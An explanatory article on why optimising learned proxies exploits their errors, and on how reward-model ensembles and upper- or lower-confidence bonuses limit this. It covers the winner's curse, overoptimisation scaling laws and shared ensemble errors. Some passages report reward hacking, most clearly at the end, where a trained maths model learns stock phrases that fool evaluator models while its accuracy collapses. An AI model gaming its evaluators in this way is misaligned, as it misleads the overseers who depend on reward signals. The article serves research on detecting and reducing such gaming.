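# Ensembles of learned proxy models and upper-confidence bonuses as limits on the exploitation of proxy errors

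## How optimising a learned proxy exploits its errors

An ensemble of learned proxy models is a group of models that all predict the same quantity, usually one that is slow or expensive to measure. Researchers treat disagreement between the models about an input as a sign that their predictions for it are unreliable. An upper-confidence bonus is a multiple of this disagreement that an optimiser adds to the average prediction when it chooses what to try. Researchers use these tools in biological sequence design, black-box optimisation, the fine-tuning of image generators and the training of language models on human preferences. The bonus steers the search towards inputs on which the models disagree, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether anyone then measures the true quantity for those inputs.

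The true objective, f(x), is the quantity someone wants to maximise, such as how strongly a protein binds its target or how helpful a reader finds an answer. The oracle is whatever measures f for a chosen input x, such as a laboratory test, a simulation or a human judge. Because each measurement takes time or money, a team collects a limited number of them and fits a model, the proxy, to the results. The proxy can score any input quickly and at little expense. The optimiser searches for inputs with high proxy scores and receives no other signal.

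An input can score well because f is high there or because the proxy overestimates f there, and the score does not distinguish the two cases. The optimiser therefore selects a disproportionate number of inputs that the proxy overestimates. Selecting for high scores would cause some of this even if the proxy were unbiased. The rest occurs because the optimiser moves to inputs unlike any in the training data, where the proxy's errors are larger.

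### Picking the highest score

Suppose n candidates all have a true value of 0, and the proxy scores each one with an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over all candidates the errors average out to nothing. The optimiser keeps only the top scorer, though, and the top scorer is simply the candidate with the largest error. Its expected score is

E[top score] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

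where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. Any of the n candidates can win with a score of x, provided the other n − 1 fall below it. The integral has no simple closed form, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for small n. For n = 1,000, SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives an expected gap of 6.48 between the highest and lowest draw, and by symmetry the maximum is half of that. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, supply the values for larger n and warn against the popular approximation √(2 log n), which runs too high even for a million draws.

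| Candidates | Average top score | √(2 log n) | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 0 |

Searching more options therefore increases the overestimate, but at a slowing rate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where a manager picks the project with the highest estimated value and then tends to be disappointed by it. With three equally good options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment, meaning the average gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values, is 0.85. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction showed that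 it shrinks more slowly than the original article reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.54, and a spacing of three reduces it to 0.07.

Real candidates do differ, and then part of a high score is genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how large a part. If true values are normal with mean m and variance V, and independent normal errors have mean 0 and variance E, then a candidate with proxy score s has an expected true value of

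m + (s − m) × V / (V + E).

If V = E = 1 and m = 0, the scores have standard deviation √2, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.58 on average. Its expected true value is half that, 2.29, so the winner is a good candidate with an inflated score. Smith and Winkler's remedy applies the same Bayesian logic by shrinking each estimate towards the average before believing it.

Under the formula's assumptions, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. Selection makes the forecast too optimistic, but searching harder never makes the outcome worse on average. If the true objective falls as the proxy score rises, the errors must either have a different distribution or depend on which region the optimiser has searched.

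Selection alone can still mislead badly when measurements are few. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the best rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. There was no learned proxy. The score on those items served as the proxy, and its error came from the small sample and its repeated use. Final scores on the selection items exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on their predecessor, so there were many chances to keep one that was no better but scored well by luck.

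### Moving away from the training data

An invented example illustrates the other mechanism. Let the true objective be f(x) = 2x − x², which rises until x = 1 and then falls. The oracle has measured it, without noise, only between x = 0 and x = 0.5. A straight line fitted to those measurements has slope 1.5 and is never wrong by more than about 0.04 within that range, so it would have a low error in any test on held-out points from the same range. An optimiser that maximises the line's prediction chooses the largest x it can. At x = 3, the line predicts about 4.5, but the true value is −3.

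This error is systematic, so more measurements between 0 and 0.5 would not remove it. Only a measurement further out would reveal it. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and an optimiser will then lengthen answers past the point where it helps. Machine-learning researchers call inputs outside the range of the training data out of distribution, and the movement towards them distribution shift.

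Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the problem persists despite the usual safeguards. They studied the common practice in management science of fitting a model to past outcomes, choosing the decisions that look best under a fitted model, and reporting the gain that a fitted model predicts. Of 55 papers they found in one journal, 53 did this. They then simulated matching refugees to cities, calibrating the simulation to a real programme but ensuring that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%, in line with the 22 to 75% in published work. In a separate theoretical example, the spurious gains could be arbitrarily large even though the model was accurate and stable on held-out data, past assignments were random, the model family included the true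 model, and separate samples were used to choose decisions and to evaluate them.

The last of those safeguards would be enough if the only errors were due to chance, because a fresh sample would have different chance errors. It fails here because both models share a bias. Flexible models need regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards the average where data are sparse. They therefore overestimate an option that has a bad true outcome but few past observations. Such cases are rare in the historical data, so the bias there is small, but a new decision rule can make them common. The simulation does not prove that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the refugee-matching teams developed estimates that do not rely on a fitted outcome model, and these indicated real gains.

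### Reward models and the policies trained on them

Most of the direct measurements of proxy exploitation come from language models. The oracle there is a person who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model is a proxy fitted to many such choices: it takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score R(x, y). The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ is

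P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in score, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and researchers have to recentre the scores of two reward models before comparing them. The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

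The generator of the answers is called the policy, and there are two common ways to optimise it against the reward model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. This is the selection problem above in its purest form. Researchers measure how far it moves the output from the original policy with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the new procedure makes the answers it gives. For best-of-n the value is

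KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be an answer's position when all possible answers are ranked by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence from the single-draw distribution is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give about 10.

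Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's own parameters, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone it can travel very far from the starting point. Most practitioners therefore subtract a KL penalty, and the policy maximises

R(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new policy gives much more often than the old one would have done loses part of its score. The motive is distribution shift. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain, the training pairs came from the reference policy, so the further the optimised policy departs from it, the more the reward model has to judge answers of a kind it has never seen.

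The KL penalty applies to every departure from the initial policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against a single reward model, with a quarter of that model's training labels deliberately wrong, they needed a penalty coefficient of β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the policy ended up markedly worse than it could have been.

### The measured over-optimisation curve

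Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall, even though the proxy's score still rises. People had noticed this many times in preference training but had not measured it well, because tracking the true objective would require fresh human judgements at every step. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true objective. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

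The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two short formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, beyond which the optimised output would be worse than unoptimised output. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is rougher and cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

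The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between its slope and a to selection on noise, and they attribute b, which bends the true objective's curve down, mainly to out-of-distribution failure. This interpretation of the fitted curves is consistent with the earlier argument that selection on well-behaved noise cannot make the true objective fall, but they did not separate the two kinds of error experimentally.

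Larger proxies had a smaller b, which delayed and softened the decline. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policy size made little difference, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, which makes the penalty equivalent to stopping early, though the team suspected that this result depends on training settings.

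The design is limited because the gold model is itself a learned model of human preferences, built similarly to the proxies, and its labels contain no noise. The design also leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. The same pattern still appears in practice. In slides for a course on preference training, Lambert describes runs in which the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline, often because the answers have become wordy and confident without becoming more useful.

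Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with current models: a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n up to 8,192. They wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. Their theoretical answer goes back to the best of many normal draws. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can expect to do better than the best of about 2pM draws. With s for the spread of true rewards and K for the permitted KL, they prove that

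gain ≤ s √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Whichever is scarcer, data or permitted movement, limits the peak gold score. In the experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score increased linearly with √log M. With noiseless labels, this fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fits about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns. Increasing M 500-fold raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6, so a large gain in the peak score would require collecting far more of the same comparisons.

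### Whether new measurements arrive

Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs to compare are chosen in advance, without any knowledge of the rewards. Much of the benefit that ensembles and bonuses can offer depends on relaxing this assumption, and three situations need to be distinguished.

In some projects, a team collects oracle measurements once, fits the proxy to them and optimises against it without measuring again. No new data will correct an overestimate that the optimiser finds, so the only protection is to keep the optimiser away from inputs where overestimates are likely. Standard preference training with a single round of labels works this way, as do the main experiments of Gao and colleagues.

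Laboratory teams typically test designed sequences in a few large batches, refitting the proxy after each batch before designing the next. Preference training can follow the same pattern. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each time gathering new comparisons on answers from the latest policy. Within a round the proxy is fixed, so the optimiser can exploit it freely until the next results come back. A batch wasted on one shared error uses up a large part of the budget.

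When measurements are spread throughout training, the oracle evaluates small samples of the policy's current output at short intervals, and the proxy changes along with the policy. An overestimate then lasts only briefly if the samples include the inputs where it occurs.

Gao and colleagues roughly estimate how much repeated labelling helps. They split a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and assume that a and b stay the same and that distances add up. The reinforcement-learning formula then gives a final gold score of d (a − b log d + b log k), which is b d log k higher than for a single round. The improvement acts only on the b term, so relabelling reduces the loss from leaving the training data but not the loss from selecting on noise.

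An ensemble of proxies, trained on the same task with different random choices or data samples, adds an estimate of where the errors lie. Four quantities recur from here on:

- μ(x) is the mean of the members' scores for input x.
- σ(x), the disagreement, is the standard deviation of those scores.
- The upper-confidence score is μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ > 0 sets the size of the bonus.
- The lower-confidence score is μ(x) − κσ(x), which turns the same term into a penalty.

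Optimism means choosing inputs by their upper-confidence score, and pessimism means choosing them by their lower-confidence score. Pessimism is the standard choice when no new measurements will be made. Optimism favours inputs whose scores may be far too high, so it can limit exploitation only if the oracle then measures those inputs and the proxy is trained on the results.

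## How to build an ensemble and compute its disagreement

The upper-confidence and lower-confidence scores both need a value of σ(x) for every input the optimiser considers. To get one, a team trains K proxies on the same oracle measurements but lets something random differ between them, such as their starting weights. It then scores the new input with every member. If rₖ(x) is the score from member k, then

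- the mean is μ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(x),
- the variance is σ²(x) = (1/K) Σₖ (rₖ(x) − μ(x))²,
- the disagreement σ(x) is the square root of the variance.

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, divides by K − 1 instead of K. For two members whose scores are 5 apart, σ is then 3.54 rather than 2.5. With K fixed, this multiplies every σ by the same factor, which a smaller κ cancels, so the choice of divisor matters mainly when comparing values of κ between papers.

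A spread estimated from a few members is rough. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, σ is typically off by about a third with five members, a quarter with ten and 7% with 100. An optimiser that adds a multiple of σ to μ will favour inputs where either estimate is too high.

### Why members diverge away from the data

Take the earlier invented example, where f(x) = 2x − x² and the oracle has measured only between x = 0 and x = 0.5. Three different curves stay within about 0.04 of every measurement:

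| Member | Prediction at x = 0.25 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x + 0.04 | 0.42 | 4.54 |
| 2(1 − e⁻ˣ) | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| 2x − x² | 0.44 | −3.00 |
| Mean μ | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Disagreement σ | 0.01 | 3.12 |

The data give little reason to prefer one curve to another, but the prediction at x = 3 depends heavily on which curve is used. The large σ there indicates that the data do not determine the prediction. An ensemble of three straight lines would have given similar but wrong predictions at x = 3, so a small σ does not prove that the mean is right.

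In practice the members usually share one architecture and differ in their random starting weights. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, set out why this is enough for very wide neural networks. Before training, each network already computes some arbitrary function of its input, start(x). Training on inputs X with measured values Y turns this into

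trained(x) = start(x) + k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − start(X)).

Here k, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the prediction for another. At a training input, the correction cancels the starting function and leaves the measured value. For an input with little similarity to any training input, the correction is close to zero and the arbitrary starting function remains. Members with different starting weights therefore match at the data and differ elsewhere. Over infinitely many members, the variance is

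σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x).

The first term is the spread before training, and the second is how much the data reduce it. With a single training input, and similarity scaled so that every input has similarity 1 to itself, the variance is 1 − s², where s is the similarity between x and the training input. The variance is 0 at the training input, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1 at a similarity of 0. The formula does not contain the measured values Y, so in this idealised case disagreement depends on where the oracle has measured and not on the results.

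The argument for reading disagreement at x as epistemic uncertainty is that a measurement at x would remove it. The derivation assumes infinitely wide networks, a squared-error loss, infinitely small training steps and a particular adjustment to the starting functions. The derivation applies only loosely to reward models, because they start from pretrained weights that are mostly not random.

### Separating disagreement from noise

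Human choices are noisy, as are repeated laboratory tests of one sequence, and more data will not remove this noise. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate it from disagreement. Let pₖ be member k's predicted probability that a person prefers the first of two answers. The variance of the resulting label, scored 1 or 0, is

(variance of pₖ across members) + (average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)).

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is noise. If every member predicts 50%, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25, so all the uncertainty is noise. If one member predicts 10% and another 90%, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. The average prediction is 50% and the total is 0.25 in both cases, but more labels would substantially reduce the uncertainty only in the second case. For a numerical measurement, each member can output a noise variance alongside its prediction, and the average of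 those variances replaces the second term.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fitted reward models to human comparisons of summaries. They report that the noise varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. A team that picks pairs for labelling because the average prediction is near 50% may therefore spend much of its budget on pairs that people disagree about.

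### Making the members differ

The simplest method is a deep ensemble, which consists of several neural networks, each trained separately on all the data with its own random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. An ensemble of K networks requires K training runs, K models in memory and K scoring passes for each input. The seed has less effect in reward models, because each network usually begins as a copy of the same pretrained language model and only the new final layer starts with random weights.

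Bootstrapping also varies the data. The classical version draws N examples with replacement from a dataset of N for each member, so each member misses about 37% of the dataset. Gleave and Irving used a simpler rule that gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, separately for each member. Each member learns from about half the comparisons, and in an ensemble of five, about one comparison in 32 is used by no member. Bootstrapping adds variety but loses this data, and in their tests its benefit over varying only the final layers was too small to distinguish from chance.

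Random prior functions make direct use of the arbitrary starting function. Each member is the sum of two networks,

rₖ(x) = gₖ(x) + c × hₖ(x),

where hₖ is a random network that never changes, c sets its scale, and only gₖ learns. Near the data, gₖ learns to offset hₖ so that the sum fits the measurements. Elsewhere it has no reason to, and the random part keeps the members apart. The method adds a second network to every scoring pass, and someone has to choose c, which largely determines how big σ can get far from the data.

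A penalty on the weights has a similar purpose. Training adds λ‖θₖ − θₖ⁽⁰⁾‖² to the loss, where θₖ are the weights of member k and θₖ⁽⁰⁾ are its own random starting weights. The data outweigh the penalty where they are informative, and elsewhere the members stay near their different starting points. The penalty matters most for small members. A linear layer on fixed features generally has one best fit once there are plenty of varied comparisons, so without the penalty all members would converge on it if trained long enough. If λ is too large, the members fit the data poorly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a system for choosing which answers to compare, shrinks λ exponentially over successive rounds of labelling, because the training steps that pull members together are largest early on.

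In all these methods, the reward models in an ensemble share one pretrained network. Gleave and Irving suspected that this limits the ensemble's diversity. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, and the resulting reward models disagreed more on new kinds of answers than those with shared pretraining. This is by far the most expensive option, and few teams can repeat pretraining at the scale of current language models.

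### Cheaper ensembles

Even without new pretraining runs, K full copies of a large model often require too much compute to train or too much memory to hold. The usual ways to reduce these requirements all make the ensemble less diverse in some way.

| Method | Cost beyond a single proxy | Diversity given up |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads on a shared network | Very little | Every head receives the same features |
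| Low-rank adapters | Little memory, but a full scoring pass per member | Members stay close to one pretrained model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No extra training runs, but repeated scoring | Members are random thinnings of one trained model |
| Bayesian linear head | One matrix | Only the final layer varies |
| Single-model variance estimate | One extra network | There are no separate members |

A head is a small network that turns the shared network's internal features into a score. Melikidze and colleagues and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both keep the shared network frozen and train only the heads. The shared network, which accounts for most of the computation, then runs only once per answer, however many heads there are. The ten-head reward model in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) has 20,480 trainable parameters and takes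 up 9.34 GB, nearly all of it the shared network. Ten separate copies would need ten times that. But if the shared network gives two answers almost the same features, no head can score them very differently, even if one is good and the other bad.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three linear heads on one shared network with three full reward models. The study trained policies on the minimum of the three scores and evaluated them with a larger gold reward model. Both versions reached similar gold scores, and the shared version needed one pass through the training data where the full models had three. The result is encouraging, but it covers only 1.3-billion-parameter proxies on one dataset, and similar gold scores do not show that the two versions disagree about the same answers.

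Low-rank adapters let members differ throughout the network. For each large weight matrix W, member k uses W + BₖAₖ. Training adjusts the thin matrices Bₖ and Aₖ and leaves W frozen. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin dimension is 8, each member adds 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in a full copy of W. Because the adapters alter the features at every layer, the members cannot share a scoring pass.

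Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. If it stays on during scoring, repeated passes over the same input give different scores, and their standard deviation serves as σ. *RewardUQ* places the dropout just before the final layer, so only that layer has to run again. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which is a design choice rather than a property of the data.

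A Bayesian linear head computes disagreement with a formula instead of a sample of members. For an answer with feature vector z, the disagreement is σ = √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H is the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all training pairs, where z⁺ belongs to the preferred answer and z⁻ to the other, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Disagreement is large in directions along which few training pairs differed.

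Zanger and colleagues estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble without training an ensemble. The second term of their variance formula is exactly what a wide network would predict at x if its training labels were the similarities between x and each training input. They train one network to make that prediction for any x and subtract it from k(x, x). On small image datasets, their method assigned higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.0% for 15 separate networks, 92.3% for three and 85.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. They did not test it on reward models. The method provides no individual scores, so an optimiser cannot use the minimum or pick a member at random.

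*RewardUQ* compared small heads, adapters, dropout and the Bayesian head on preference data, using a score that credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than small heads on one of the three training datasets. Both methods use a frozen network and improved considerably when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. With a generic language model as the base, adapters and dropout did better. The comparison did not include optimising a policy against any of the models.

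### Reward models that differ only by a constant

Training a proxy on laboratory measurements fixes the level of its scores, but training it on pairwise choices leaves an additive constant in the scores undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can vary from prompt to prompt, which causes problems when researchers combine models.

Suppose member A scores three answers to a prompt as 1, 2 and 4, and member B scores them as 6, 7 and 9. Both members rank the answers in the same order, and both assign a 95% probability to a person preferring the third answer to the first. But their scores differ by 5 on every answer, so σ = 2.5 for each.

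These three answers all receive the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how an optimiser ranks them. If B scores the second answer 6 instead of 7, the members now disagree about that answer, but their scores for it are only 4 apart, so its σ falls to 2. It then receives a smaller bonus than the two answers on which they agree. Taking the minimum score also fails, because it always returns A's score and ignores B's.

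Bounds on choice probabilities can also be too wide. *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues calculate the highest plausible chance that one answer beats another by comparing its upper-confidence score with the other's lower-confidence score, and they reverse this for the lowest. With A and B in their original form and κ = 1, the third answer's lead over the first ranges from −2 to 8. Its chance of winning therefore ranges from 12% to 99.97%, even though it is 95% under both members.

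One solution is to centre the members during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of

(rₖ(x, y⁺) + rₖ(x, y⁻))²

to each member's loss, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other. The penalty pulls the two scores towards equal distances either side of zero. For the first and third answers above, it would lower A by 2.5 and B by 7.5, and both members would then give −1.5 and 1.5. Melikidze and colleagues and *RewardUQ* use the same penalty. It acts only on training prompts, so some offset may return on new ones. A team can also centre after training by subtracting each member's average score over a fixed set of answers to the same prompt.

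Another solution is to measure the spread of the difference rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′) across members, since any constant cancels. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, did this for ten reward models with identical training data and settings, whose scores ran from 1 to 20. If the members' errors on two answers were independent, the difference would have about twice the variance of a single score. Instead, the average variance fell from 4.22 for single scores to 2.37 for differences on chat prompts, and from 4.71 to 0.09 on reasoning prompts. Most of the apparent disagreement on reasoning prompts was therefore common to both answers. A constant shift would produce this pattern, but so could pairs of very similar answers. The remaining variance on chat prompts shows that the members also differed in the score gap they gave between two answers.

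The spread of the predicted choice probability also removes constants, and Gleave and Irving used it to pick comparisons for labelling. It ranks pairs differently from the spread of the reward difference. If one member scores answer A 5 above answer B and another scores it 9 above, the difference has σ = 2, but the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.99%, with a spread of only 0.003. If one member scores A 1 above B and the other scores it 1 below, the difference has σ = 1 and the probabilities have a spread of 0.23. The spread of the probability is therefore largest for pairs whose winner is in doubt. The spread of the reward difference suits an optimiser better because it also reflects uncertainty about the size of the lead. The optimiser can compute σ for a single answer by comparing it with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt.

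## When disagreement reveals proxy error and when it misses it

An optimiser can use σ(x) to detect unreliable scores only if σ(x) is large where the ensemble's mean is wrong. Checking this requires oracle measurements at inputs that the members did not train on. Researchers compare σ(x) with the error |μ(x) − f(x)| across these inputs, usually using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if sorting the inputs by σ(x) also sorts them by error, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

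Even an ideal ensemble would fall short of 1, because σ describes the typical size of an error and any single error can be small by luck. *POETS* (2026), a method for optimising language models with an ensemble of policies, considers this ceiling for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between σ² and the squared error. Suppose each error equals σ × Z, where Z is a standard normal draw independent of σ. With v for σ², the correlation is

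√( Var(v) / (3 Var(v) + 2 E[v]²) ),

which stays below 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the standard deviation of v across inputs equals its mean, the correlation is 0.45, and if it is half the mean, 0.30. Rank correlations also have a ceiling that depends on how much σ varies over the test inputs. A modest correlation is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble, and correlations from different test sets are hard to compare.

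### Measured correlations

In reward models, ensemble disagreement correlates only weakly with error. To measure error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and compared each ensemble's probabilities with the true ones. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, although it rose modestly with more members and larger models. The ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated against human choices, so good calibration does not guarantee that disagreement will show where an ensemble is wrong.

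In world models, disagreement correlates more strongly with error, but only for some inputs. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after a series of actions, so that a planner can test them without performing them. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five such models with different random seeds. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, which kept the robot in familiar situations, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.678. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027, with a 95% interval that included zero. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the relation weakened as either became less familiar.

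One possible fix is to combine disagreement with a direct measure of distance from the training data. In Vakalis's tests, an equal-weight combination slightly improved the ranking for the original five models. The same combination, applied unchanged to two other families of world model, lowered the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. Distance alone did much worse than disagreement in both families.

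Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, found a similar pattern in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. Their world model had ten heads, each trained on a different bootstrap sample. In a simulated maze, they sorted held-out situations into ten groups by disagreement and compared the groups' prediction errors over 15 steps. Close to the expert's path, groups with more disagreement generally had larger errors. Further away, the relation was weaker, and error no longer rose consistently with disagreement.

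The same team measured what happens when disagreement directs data collection. On a fixed set of situations that the main policy visits, they recorded how much each step of new experience reduced disagreement. Collecting data with a plain disagreement bonus added to the imitation reward reduced disagreement less per step than using the imitation reward alone. The most efficient collector received the bonus only to the extent that the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour afterwards. This comparison measured disagreement, so it does not directly show how much accuracy each collector gained. In a separate test, the plain bonus also led to worse imitation late in training, most clearly on a running task and a maze.

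In both world-model studies, disagreement ranked errors best near the training data. An optimiser tends to move away from that region, so the correlation between disagreement and error on ordinary held-out data probably overstates how useful σ will be during optimisation.

### Errors that every member shares

Each member's error at an input can be split into a part c that all members share and a part u that is specific to that member. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble of K members does to each part. If the parts are independent, with variances C and U, then

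- the variance of the mean's error is C + U/K,
- the expected value of σ² is U × (K − 1)/K.

The second formula does not include the shared variance C. The table applies both formulas to five members, and each member's error always has a total variance of 1.

| Shared variance C | Specific variance U | Typical error of the mean | Typical σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
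| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

As the shared part grows, the mean gets worse and the disagreement shrinks. Adding members reduces U/K but doesn't change C. With very many members, the mean's error is almost entirely shared, while σ measures only the specific errors that averaging has already removed. Disagreement can then rank errors only to the extent that the shared and specific parts grow at the same inputs, such as those far from the data.

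No calculation on the members' scores can recover the error they all share. Suppose every member overestimates an answer by 2 points. Their scores would be the same if the answer were really 2 points better and the members were right. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version of this and conclude that telling the two cases apart requires an outside measurement or extra assumptions.

Shared errors have several sources. If labellers favour long answers regardless of content, every member trained on their comparisons will learn the same preference. Members with the same architecture and data may also extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as the three straight lines did in the earlier example. A common base network is another source, because the members can disagree only about properties that its features represent. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a robot world model with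 five heads on a shared network and found that each member shared 89% of its parameters with the others. In forecasts of up to 100 steps, five fully separate models had half the ratio of error to disagreement. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so independence may not explain the whole improvement.

Afrin and Shihab express the overlap as an effective number of members, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between members' errors. A panel of four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5, corresponding to ρ ≈ 0.56. However, they measured errors against another learned model, and any independent noise in that model looks like an error that all members share, so the true effective size could be higher.

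In another of their tests, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and reward models were used to select one. Selecting by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for single models. Most of the possible improvement was still missed, since about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

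Ensemble members from different model families can still share errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems without giving it the answers. Four language models from different families, including the one being trained, each estimated the probability that a solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these estimates. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The trained model had learned to use stock phrases that most of the evaluators treated as signs of a correct solution.

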